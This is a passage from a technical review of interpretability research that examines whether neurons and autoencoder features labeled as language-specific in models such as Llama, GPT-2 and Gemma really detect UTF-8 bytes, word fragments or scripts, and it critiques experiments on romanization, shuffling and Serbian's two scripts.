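If a tokenizer merges E1 83 and leaves the third byte separate, we would expect a similar pair of features for Georgian. Each would be active on about half the tokens of a Georgian page, just below LAPE's threshold of 0.515 in the largest Llama 2.

A unit like the second Chinese feature could reach even that threshold. Suppose a tokenizer keeps one in ten Georgian letters whole and splits each of the others into two tokens. Ten letters then take 19 tokens, and a unit that is active whenever a letter is complete is active on ten of those tokens, or 53%. A researcher who saw it respond to whole letters might rule out any link with bytes, although nine of its ten activations would be on the last byte of a split letter.

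Tokenization can also shape features in plain Latin characters. The model has a feature for single digits in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. This feature predicts that the next token won't be a digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

### From features to neurons

None of these features corresponds to a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues looked through the 20 strongest examples for each of the model's 512 neurons and found Arabic script in only one example. The neuron that correlates best with A/1/3450 responds to a mixture of non-English languages. It is also the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. Another neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

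This limits how far the Arabic and Hebrew results apply to the neuron counts. A neuron that is active on many languages has a high entropy, so LAPE wouldn't select it, even if byte features contribute to its activity. The results apply more directly to studies that score SAE features. Neurons in larger models may specialize more, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons to divide among its tasks, but an experiment on 512 neurons can't show whether they do.

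A unit's depth also affects how likely it is to be a pure byte detector. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examines 3.5 million SAE features in five models for those that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants. These features are concentrated in layer 0, the first layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, other kinds of feature abruptly replace them within the early layers. The study's abstract doesn't mention bytes, but a single byte is a vocabulary item, so detectors of the current byte should also be most common near the input. A unit in a late layer that responds to bytes is more likely to depend on context or to help choose the next byte.

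The type of autoencoder matters too. At comparable model scale, the proportion of single-token features in layer 0 was about 46 times higher in one collection of autoencoders for Gemma than in one for Llama. The two collections use different training objectives, so if we found more byte detectors in Gemma than in Llama, we couldn't assume that the difference came from the models or their tokenizers.

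The number of features an autoencoder can learn has a similar effect. In Bricken and colleagues' smaller sets of features, some were active on every instance of one token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. In larger sets, these split into features for P in different contexts. A feature for E1 83 might likewise split into one for the start of a Georgian word and others for particular endings. With the larger autoencoder, the same model could then appear to have fewer byte detectors and more features for Georgian vocabulary.

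### Learning which byte can follow

Units like these would be useful to a model that writes text in byte tokens, because it has to track how much of a character is still missing. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns this. They trained a 355-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and tested 420 training checkpoints. They chose a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens with byte fallback, so that bytes made up 56.1% of the Chinese tokens and 22.7% of all tokens. In one test they gave the model only the first bytes of a character, and in another they put those bytes after the beginning of a sentence in which the character belonged.

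Without context, the model took about twice as long to learn to produce valid UTF-8 as to learn general prediction. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stabilized after 2.1 billion tokens, while the validity score stabilized after 4.2 billion. When the model had a preceding sentence as context, validity stabilized before perplexity. The delay therefore applies when a model must complete a character without any preceding text, which seldom happens.

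The validity score is also lenient because it gives partial credit for characters that the model begins correctly but doesn't finish. At the end of training, the score was 96.21% for common characters without context. Only 50.47% of the same outputs were fully valid, although some of the rest may have failed only because they stopped in the middle of a character.

The model seems to have learned the rule largely through particular lead bytes. Its training data contained only one four-byte character, a heart emoji. When Moon and colleagues supplied only the first byte of other four-byte characters, the model produced the bytes of that emoji in all 43 cases, scoring 0%. It scored 48.2% on three-byte characters that it also hadn't seen in training. These results fit features such as A/1/1016, which link one lead byte to its usual continuations, better than they fit a single general rule for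 all characters. But the study tested only outputs, so it can't show what each of the model's units contributes.

Choosing the correct character was harder than producing a valid one. Even with a sentence as context, the model completed the intended character only 60.30% of the time. Moon and colleagues examined 51 errors in which the model produced a wrong byte even though it gave the correct bytes a higher probability overall. In all 51, the wrong byte was a continuation byte. After the lead byte E3 it was always 80 (eight cases), and after EC it was always 97 (four cases). The model produced the right kind of byte but defaulted to a particular one instead of the one the character required. These 51 errors were selected by comparing probabilities, so the others may be different.

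In Georgian, predicting a default second byte after E1 would nearly always work, since 83 follows E1 in every modern letter. But the model would first have to detect that the text was Georgian, because Amharic and Khmer characters have different bytes after E1. A unit that is active on E1 in Georgian text and raises the probability of 83 would depend on both the byte and the surrounding language or script. Testing the unit only on Georgian text wouldn't show which of the two was missing when it was inactive.

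Moon and colleagues also tested ten public models on Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Llama 2 completed 33.1% correctly and Mistral 7B 23.3%, compared with 1.0% or less for the Llama 3.2 models and 2.4% or less for the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with small vocabularies do better because they get more training on bytes. Models with large vocabularies may also do badly because their tokenizers normally keep these characters whole, which makes the byte sequences in the test rare in their training data. The low scores for the Llama 3.2 models are therefore weak evidence of how they handle Amharic, which their tokenizer does break into partial characters.

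### Labels on public features

The website Neuronpedia shows the output weights of SAE features, short descriptions written by language models, and often some text that activates the features. Several features have descriptions that link them to languages or accents, while other information on the same page suggests that they relate to bytes.

One feature in the smallest GPT-2 model is labeled "accented characters from different languages". Its ten highest output weights belong to symbols such as ¼, ĥ and ¸. GPT-2's vocabulary represents raw bytes with printable symbols, and these ten represent BC, 83, 96, BE, 92, BF, B8, BB, B9 and 98. All are continuation bytes, which follow the first byte of a multi-byte character. The feature's examples include Greek, Russian, Korean and Chinese text, phonetic symbols and the mark in "70′", the minute of a football goal. These examples have multi-byte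 characters in common, not accents.

The stand-ins might even have caused the label, because Russian text written in them is full of symbols such as Ñ and Ð, which a language model could easily describe as accented letters. The ten bytes include 83, the second byte of every modern Georgian letter, and B8 and B9, the second bytes of Thai characters. The feature could therefore help GPT-2 write either script without being specific to one of them, so activity in a Thai sentence is not enough to call it a Thai feature.

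A second GPT-2 feature, from layer 7, has two conflicting labels, each generated by a different language model. One is "Hebrew text", and the other refers to non-Latin scripts, particularly Arabic letters. The output weights on Neuronpedia support the Arabic label. Seven of the top ten tokens are whole Arabic letters, two are the lone lead bytes D9 and D8, and one joins a whole letter to the first byte of the next. Neither Hebrew letters nor their lead byte, D7, appear in the top ten. This mix of letters and lead bytes closely resembles the outputs of A/1/3450 in the one-layer model.

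The weakest example is a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B. One of its labels is "technical jargon", and the other describes fragments of multi-byte characters such as curly quotation marks. Neuronpedia lists no activating text for it, and its output weights are tiny, ranging from −0.07 to 0.07. This information isn't enough to choose between the labels.

Even the better examples are weak evidence about what activates a feature. Output weights show which tokens a feature promotes, and in a model with many layers they don't account for the effects of later layers. None of these entries appears to report an experiment that varied the bytes and measured the feature's response. The labels also come from models that saw only a selection of examples, so two conflicting labels may each describe part of the feature's activity.

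An accurate label can also fail when the script changes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, to vary the script while keeping the language and wording constant. Karne selected features from Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described the content, then checked whether the same features were active on the Serbian version.

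They often weren't. The table gives the share of cases in which a feature was silent on a sentence with the same meaning.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in the other versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne thinks this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rare in training data. But the Cyrillic version also reaches the model as different tokens, and the comparison can't separate that from rarity. The results show that the examples behind a label can be a poor guide to what the feature does in another script. They don't measure how often a label such as "Georgian text" is wrong, because the labels here describe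 content rather than language.

However, most of the active features stayed active when the script changed. Karne measured the overlap between two versions of a sentence by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on either. The overlap averaged 0.73 for Serbian in its two scripts, compared with 0.50 for Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. But these figures come from the last token of each sentence, which is presumably usually a full stop. Features that detect bytes within a letter would mostly be inactive there, so many of them could still be active earlier in the sentence despite the high overlap.

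### Byte prefixes that carry meaning

In Chinese, a unit that detects bytes can also pick out characters with related meanings. Many characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for tea (茶) and stem (茎), for example, share the "grass" radical. Unicode arranges characters largely by radical, so these two also share their first two bytes, E8 8C.

Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, measured how often characters with the same leading bytes share a radical, using 4,895 characters. Pairs with the same first two bytes share a radical about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for pairs that share only the first byte and 2% for random pairs. A unit that responds to the bytes E8 8C could therefore look like, and to some extent be, a unit for plants.

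Haslett then tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 draw on these prefixes. The models judged pairs of characters that either shared a radical or didn't, and either shared a first token or didn't. All three were more likely to report a shared radical when the first tokens matched. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reported a shared radical more often for pairs that shared only a first token than for pairs that shared only a radical. A shared first token also raised the models' ratings of similarity in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.59 for GPT-4, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1. These effects remained after Haslett accounted for shared radicals and for how similarly people use the characters in text.

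Splitting a character can make a task easier. When two characters shared a radical, GPT-4 gave the correct answer a probability of 98.6% if each character was split into three bytes, and 21.9% if each was a single token. The advantage may come simply from the repeated first byte, because almost all of the split characters with the same radical begin with the same byte. Haslett regards this repetition as the useful information in a byte token rather than a flaw in the comparison. The experiments examined the models' answers, so it remains unknown whether particular units respond to these first bytes.

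A byte prefix usually carries much less information in other languages than in Chinese. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) tested whether words that share a token have related meanings in 41 languages. In its sample of 36,337 Arabic words, 63% begin with the byte D8, so that byte is almost useless as a clue to meaning. With GPT-4's tokenizer, sharing a token was a better clue than sharing a stretch of the same length only in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic letters. With GPT-4o's longer tokens, the same was true in most of the other languages, so Haslett and Cai found the problem mainly where tokens were short.

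A unit that responds only to the Georgian prefix E1 83 can indicate the script but nothing more specific. The two Thai prefixes separate some kinds of character from others, but the difference relates to spelling, not meaning.

Ethiopic bytes carry more information about sound. Unicode gives each consonant a row of eight places, one for each vowel form, and a two-byte prefix covers eight rows. The prefix E1 88, for example, covers h, l, m, r, s and a few similar consonants. Within a prefix, characters with the same vowel have third bytes that differ by multiples of eight. A unit that responds to a group of third bytes in Amharic could therefore be responding to a vowel, and recording which bytes activate it would show whether they have this spacing.

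## Units that respond to words split into many pieces

A unit can depend on how a tokenizer splits words without depending on any particular byte. When a word reaches a model in several pieces, some of the model's units help identify the word they form. Researchers call this process detokenization and have studied it mostly in English, where words rarely split into more than a few pieces.

### How the pieces of a word combine

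*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. A token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the last piece is the first whose vector can represent the whole word. In early layers, the attention step brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward step then combines it with the last piece.

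In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at a word's last piece identifies the word. They took this vector from Llama 2 and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7 of 32, the model reproduced the original word in 64% of cases. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words, which may mean that the model doesn't store those words as units. A separate classifier told real words from shuffled pieces with 89% accuracy at the last piece, but only 61% at the second-to-last.

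To test the feed-forward step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the feed-forward outputs that most resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. This test is partly circular, because they chose the outputs and measured the result with the same method. In a second test that avoids this problem, removing the outputs that matched a country's name cut the model's accuracy in naming the country's capital from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% for random removals.

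Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more cleanly. They paired split words that share one piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama 2 recovers "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. When they copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved 53% of the way towards "poor". When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output had almost no effect, and copying the feed-forward output moved the result 53% of the way.

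Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the step's output up and down, saw the result change smoothly, and concluded that the model composes the word instead of looking it up. But they scaled the output after the layer had produced it, and scaling a retrieved vector would probably also have a gradual effect. The disagreement matters here because a stored word might have its own neuron, while a composed one need not.

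### Neurons that recognize combinations

Nelson Elhage and colleagues first directly observed such neurons in their 2022 work on softmax linear units, a design meant to make neurons easier to interpret. As Feucht and colleagues summarize, some early neurons were active on the last token of a multi-token word, a famous name or a compound noun. Other neurons, in late layers, helped produce words piece by piece. For example, one might be active on "st" and promote "rag" to produce "straggler". A late neuron that promotes the next byte of a Georgian letter would work similarly.

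In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied 21 compound terms, such as "social security", in the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They looked for neurons that were active on the two words together but not on either word in another pair. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly, but in a wider collection of text the same neurons were also active on many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

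The same neuron also responds to fragments of a German word. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the piece "he" in words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those examples could easily call it a German neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model identifies a combination of words by using several such neurons together. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, although each neuron alone responded to many other things. This would let a model recognize far more words than it has neurons, so a word in Amharic may have no neuron of its own.

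The Pythia models run attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, so their first-layer neurons receive only the current token and cannot respond to combinations of tokens. A first-layer neuron that seemed specific to Amharic would therefore have to be responding to individual tokens.

### Longer words and other scripts

Amharic takes about twelve tokens per word in Llama 3.1, far more than in most of these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier used words of two to four tokens. Busigin and Pinter went up to six tokens by splitting English words that are normally a single token.

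Llama 2 needed more layers to process words with more pieces, but each piece after the third added little. By the third layer, the last piece of a two-piece word held most of the information needed to recover the word. For six-piece words, this took until the seventh layer. Each middle piece passed information forward over two or three consecutive layers. If each further piece still added less than one layer, a twelve-piece word would take at most about thirteen of Llama 2's 32 layers. The language-specific neurons that Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues found in layers 17 to 28 of Llama 3.1 would then mostly come after this process. This estimate extrapolates beyond English, to another model and to words with twice as many pieces.

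The closest follow-up in non-Latin scripts is *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026), which covers fourteen languages, including Amharic, Burmese, Gujarati, Hindi and Odia. Mehta and colleagues applied Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to parts of words as well as whole words, mainly in Qwen3, and found that the model often assembles a word from left to right. For the name "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and the whole name from the vector at "la" in the fifth layer.

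This suggests that models can combine pieces in heavily fragmented languages too. The vectors worked less well for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, including Amharic. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker internal representations. They studied vectors rather than single units, so their results can't show which neurons recognize the partial words. Their preferred method also leaves out pieces shorter than three characters, so it reveals little about how a model assembles one Ethiopic character from bytes.

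In their one test in Arabic, Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 new tokens for common words, based on the model's own vectors for those words. The model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time, close to the original model's 41.3% on the first pieces of the same words. When the new tokens were based on the average of the pieces' embeddings instead, accuracy was 11.7%. Llama 2 therefore forms usable vectors for some Arabic words, but the experiment included only words that had already passed the repetition test.

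Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from a vector in Llama 2 or Llama 3. At the last piece of a word or name, the classifiers' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers, for both the current piece and the earlier ones. It did not fall this way at other tokens. These results are limited to English, but if Amharic words behaved the same way, eleven of a word's twelve bytes could remain identifiable in later layers, so units there could still detect bytes.

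### Three kinds of fragment unit

Heavy fragmentation could involve three kinds of unit:

- A word recognizer is active when the pieces of a particular word are complete.
- A piece counter tracks position within a word, for example by being active from the fifth piece onwards.
- A run detector stays active throughout a long run of short tokens, across word boundaries.

The table uses the Amharic word አማርኛ to show how they differ. The example is constructed, not taken from a particular tokenizer's output. It assumes that the word occurs in the middle of an Amharic article and that the tokenizer splits it into single bytes.

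| Character | Pieces | Word recognizer | Piece counter (from the fifth) | Run detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| አ | 1 to 3: E1 8A A0 | silent | silent | active |
| ማ | 4 to 6: E1 88 9B | silent | active on 5 and 6 | active |
| ር | 7 to 9: E1 88 AD | silent | active | active |
| ኛ | 10 to 12: E1 8A 9B | active on 12 | active | active |

Researchers have observed word recognizers in English, although most of them also respond to other sequences. But a recognizer for this word would be active only when the word appears, and then on only one of its twelve tokens. Even a neuron that responded once to every Amharic word would be active too rarely to pass the thresholds in LAPE and SAE-LAPE. If the model also recognizes partial words, as Mehta and colleagues' results suggest, a neuron that responds to many of them could be active at the end of every character, which is still only a third of the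 tokens.

Among fragment units, piece counters and run detectors are the most likely to be mistaken for Amharic neurons, because they would be active on far more of the tokens. No published example of either was found in text from a heavily fragmented language.

The evidence for piece counters is indirect. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found neurons linked to a character's position when a model spells out an English token letter by letter. For each position, they kept neurons that ranked in the top 1% by contribution to the correct letter for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. The correct letters varied across tokens, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the result. However, the second and third letters shared many neurons. All the neurons also relate to letters the model is writing, so they don't show that a model counts the pieces of a word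 it receives.

The start of a word is also easier to detect in English, because many tokenizers include the preceding space in the word's first piece. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 could wrongly treat the "d" in "advance" + "d" as the start of a new word, predicting "raft" as the continuation. In Amharic split into bytes, every character begins with E1, so that byte can't mark the start of a word. A unit that counts the pieces in a word would need information from the last space or punctuation mark, which attention could provide.

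Run detectors are even more speculative. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that stay active through a whole passage, including one for French and one for the programming language Go. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so the token alone couldn't explain its activity. These neurons show that models can track the kind of text they are processing, but not that any neuron tracks how short the tokens are, and French is not heavily fragmented. Long web addresses or random strings of letters would be a useful test, because a run detector should be active on them and an Amharic neuron should not.

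### Frequent sequences and SAE features

SAE features raise a related problem, because an autoencoder may learn features for common token sequences whether or not they are important to the model. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the features in a set of autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens.

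Their explanation is that an autoencoder is trained to minimize its average error, and some n-grams appear in its training text millions of times more often than others. It can therefore reduce its error most by reconstructing the common ones well. They found that errors were lower for more frequent tokens and bigrams. They also propose that the most common tokens get their own features, while groups of similar, rarer tokens share a feature.

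Byte sequences can be common even in English. Two of the first 21 features that Dooms and Wilhelm examined in layer 8 have the label "Ļ", GPT-2's symbol for the byte 99. This byte ends the curly apostrophe (E2 80 99), and Dooms and Wilhelm list the bytes of curly quotation marks among the most common bigrams. The two features therefore look like byte detectors that the autoencoder learned from English punctuation. The Georgian letter კ (E1 83 99) ends in the same byte, but the labels don't show whether the features are active there too.

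Georgian could be an extreme case. Suppose a tokenizer has merged E1 83 but leaves the third byte of each letter separate. Within a modern Georgian word, E1 83 then alternates with one of 33 third bytes, so only 66 different pairs of adjacent tokens are possible. An autoencoder trained on plenty of Georgian text might learn separate features for many of these pairs. One trained mostly on English would have few examples of each pair and might combine them into one or two features, much like the pair of Tamil features that Bricken and colleagues described. A combined feature would be active throughout Georgian text and could easily be labeled "Georgian".

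This prediction assumes that short n-grams matter as much in fragmented text as in English. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate GPT-2's internal vectors. Three tokens can cover two or three English words, but only one Amharic character when the tokenizer splits the text into bytes. To process such text well, a model must use tokens from further back, so features for longer sequences may matter more. No test of this was found.

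As a partial remedy, Dooms and Wilhelm give the autoencoder a separate learned vector for each token, so its features no longer have to reconstruct the current token. Fewer than 5% of the resulting features responded to any single token on its own. In a model that receives Georgian as fragments, this method should remove many detectors of E1 83. It is less likely to remove letter detectors, because a third byte such as 99 identifies a Georgian letter only in combination with the token before it. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the method to longer n-grams, which would cover these letter detectors too.

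## Experiments that change the script or the segmentation

Researchers can't tell from additional ordinary Georgian text whether a unit depends on the language, the alphabet, the bytes or the tokens, so they have to change one and keep the others fixed.

Verma and colleagues rewrote text in Latin letters (romanization) or shuffled its words, then repeated the whole LAPE or SAE-LAPE selection and checked how many of the original units it picked again. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

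### Native script and Latin letters

The romanization experiment used the same 997 FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages: English and Spanish, which already use Latin letters, and Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. It did not cover the Thai, Georgian or Ethiopic script. ICU, a standard software library for Unicode text, romanized the sentences by fixed rules. Where the result contained marked letters such as ā and ṭ, Verma and colleagues also made a version without the marks.

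Overlap is again the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If the sets are the same size, they share three quarters of their units at an overlap of 0.6 and a little under half at 0.3.

Native and romanized text mostly selected different units, with an overlap typically below 0.3. The overlap was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 0.60 after shuffling. A unit that recognizes Hindi in any spelling should appear in both selections, so Verma and colleagues conclude that most of these units respond to written form. They call the two sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for Llama 3 8B, because an overlap of 0.25 means that sets of equal size would share 40% of their units.

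The result counts against the language explanation for most of the units, but it doesn't distinguish among the other three. When საქართველო becomes "sakartvelo", its thirty bytes become ten, the bytes E1 and 83 disappear, the tokenizer probably cuts the word into fewer pieces, and the new spelling is rare in the model's training data. So a byte detector, a fragment detector and a script detector could all drop out of the selection.

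Verma and colleagues tested whether rarity could explain the result by having the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare a translation with a human one. These are some of the scores:

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
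| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They argue that the models understand romanized text, so a lack of training on it can't be the reason for the low overlap. The Russian and Bulgarian scores support this, but the Korean and Japanese ones don't. The units may have been inactive there because the model understood little of the text. Familiarity may also affect the Hindi result. Between the 1B and the 8B Llama model, the score for romanized Hindi rose from 0.14 to 0.42, while the average overlap across languages more than doubled. Russian and Bulgarian, the two best-understood languages, are also a poor guide to scripts with three-byte letters, because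 they use Cyrillic, whose letters take two bytes each.

Repeating the selection causes a further problem, because a unit's score depends on every language in the panel, and in the romanized run all eleven were in Latin letters. A unit whose response to Hindi had not changed could still drop out of the selection if romanized Urdu, which shares much everyday vocabulary with Hindi, began to activate it. The study also can't show whether romanized text activates Latin-script detectors, because such units would be active in all eleven languages and LAPE would reject them. Verma and colleagues found almost no overlap between the units selected for romanized text and those selected for English, but the two could still have active units in common. Keeping the original set of units and measuring their activity on the new text would avoid both difficulties.

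The comparison between the two Latin versions reveals more about tokens. In the usual scholarly romanization, the Hindi word for tomato is ṭamāṭara, which takes 13 bytes in UTF-8. Without the marks it is "tamatara", which takes 8. The language, the word and the alphabet are the same, so a script detector or a language detector should respond similarly to both. Yet Verma and colleagues found that the units selected for the two versions overlapped only slightly more than those selected for native and romanized text. This suggests that many of the selected units depend on particular tokens or spellings, though both versions are unusual text on which a model may behave erratically.

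Their version of SAE-LAPE is also more likely to mistake a fragment detector for a language feature. It assigns a feature to every language in which the feature's share of active tokens is at least 80% of its highest share in any language, whereas Andrylie and colleagues used 50%. If one language in the panel has twelve tokens per word, the invented unit that is active on every piece of a word after the first counts as shared only if a second language has almost four tokens per word. With the 50% threshold, about two would be enough.

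### The argument from the middle layers

Verma and colleagues considered whether their result is an artifact of the tokenizer. Different tokens start as different vectors, so they expected little overlap in the first layers. But if the tokenizer were the whole explanation, they argue, the two versions should converge once the model has combined the tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at only about 0.3, near layer 9, and the overlap for SAE features stayed low in every layer. The two versions similarly failed to converge in the larger models.

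This shows that the separation extends beyond the input vectors. But attention carries information about tokens forward, so a unit in the middle of the network could still depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

The overlap also covers only units that passed the selection. LAPE rejects neurons that are about equally active in all languages, so if the middle layers consisted mostly of such neurons, the comparison would exclude them and measure only the few exceptions. Low overlap among the selected units is therefore weak evidence of how much of a layer the two versions share.

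The units selected for both native and romanized text are the best candidates for language detectors. Verma and colleagues tested how well each unit's average activation predicted properties of a language, such as its family, grammar and sound system, taken from the lang2vec database. Units selected for both kinds of text predicted these properties better than units selected for only one. But related languages often share a script, as Hindi and Marathi do, so a unit that responds to Devanagari could also seem to predict a language family.

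### Shuffled words

The shuffling experiment included Thai. It used FLORES+ and 1,000 examples per language from each of XNLI and PAWS-X, which cover different sets of languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, the units for Thai, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the Cyrillic-script languages were very stable, with overlaps often above 0.7. Neurons for the other languages were fairly stable too, but several Latin-script languages kept fewer of their SAE features. The selected units were active on nearly the same share of tokens as before shuffling.

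Shuffling leaves nearly all tokens unchanged, so byte, fragment and script detectors should still respond, but so should a unit that recognizes Thai vocabulary. The experiment is mainly evidence against units that depend on word order. Latin-script languages share many tokens, so a feature may need a sequence of words to tell them apart, which could explain why features for these languages were less stable. A single token is often enough to identify Thai or Korean.

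The Thai result may also arise partly because the shuffling changed little. The paper doesn't say how sentences were split into words in Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. If the program split sentences at spaces, many would have had only one or a few parts to rearrange, which would almost guarantee a high overlap. Korean, Russian and Bulgarian use spaces, so their stability is better evidence.

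### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian allows a more controlled change of script, because both its alphabets are in everyday use. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the two scripts in five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test set contained 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne recorded every SAE feature active on the last token of each sentence and measured the overlap as Verma and colleagues did.

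| Two sentences compared | Average of all models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Serbian paraphrases in one script | 0.54 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in one script | 0.31 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.21 |
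| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

On average, changing the script altered the active features less than rewording the sentence did. Karne concludes that the features represent meaning more than written form.

The unrelated sentences are more relevant to language detectors because they have no meaning in common. In the smallest model, two such sentences shared more features if they were in the same script. In the largest, the script made almost no difference, but two Serbian sentences still shared more features than a Serbian and an English one (0.21 versus 0.16). Some features in that model therefore seem to respond to Serbian in either alphabet, though they could also respond more broadly to Slavic languages or to any language other than English.

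These overlaps need not contradict those of Verma and colleagues. Karne included all active features, most of which may have nothing to do with a particular language, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that were unusually selective for a few languages. A model can use mostly the same features for both scripts even if the minority picked out by a selection score differ.

Karne also checked whether tokenization could explain the results. The two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average, and the difference had no clear relation to the overlap in features (r = 0.055, p = 0.188). Karne takes this to rule out tokenization as a confounding factor. It is reasonable evidence that the number of tokens didn't explain the results, although a correlation would be hard to detect with such small differences. The r and p values also imply about 570 data points, while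 the study has only 90 sentences in each Serbian script. The same sentences must therefore recur across models and layers, so the points aren't independent.

The check doesn't address byte fallback. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, so if Gemma's tokenizer split Cyrillic into bytes, a ten-word sentence with five letters per word would take about 100 tokens, probably several times as many as in Latin letters. The nearly equal token counts suggest that the vocabulary covers Cyrillic and that neither version contained many byte tokens. A byte detector would not have fired on either. The last token is also usually a full stop, as in Karne's study of feature labels.

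Testing bytes this way requires a language written in two scripts, only one of which the tokenizer turns into bytes. Punjabi might work in Llama 2. People in India write it in Gurmukhi, which Llama 2's tokenizer turns mostly into bytes, and people in Pakistan write it in a form of the Arabic script.

### The same text with different tokens

A cleaner test keeps the text and changes only its tokens. A vocabulary with a token for the Georgian letter ა usually also has tokens for its three bytes, E1, 83 and 90, and the single token and the three byte tokens decode to the same letter. The tokenizer always produces the same version, called the canonical tokenization, but researchers can give the model the other one directly. The table compares this test with the changes described so far.

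| Change | Alphabet | Bytes | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanization | different | different | different | different |
| Removing marks from romanized text | same | some different | different | often different |
| Shuffling words | same | same | nearly the same | nearly the same |
| Serbian Latin to Cyrillic | different | different | different | nearly the same |
| New segmentation | same | same | different | different, unless matched |

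Models can often read text that is tokenized in an unfamiliar way, at least in English. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split at random into other valid tokens, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. The losses were larger and depended heavily on the model. The table gives the average relative drop in score.

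| Model | Random segmentation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

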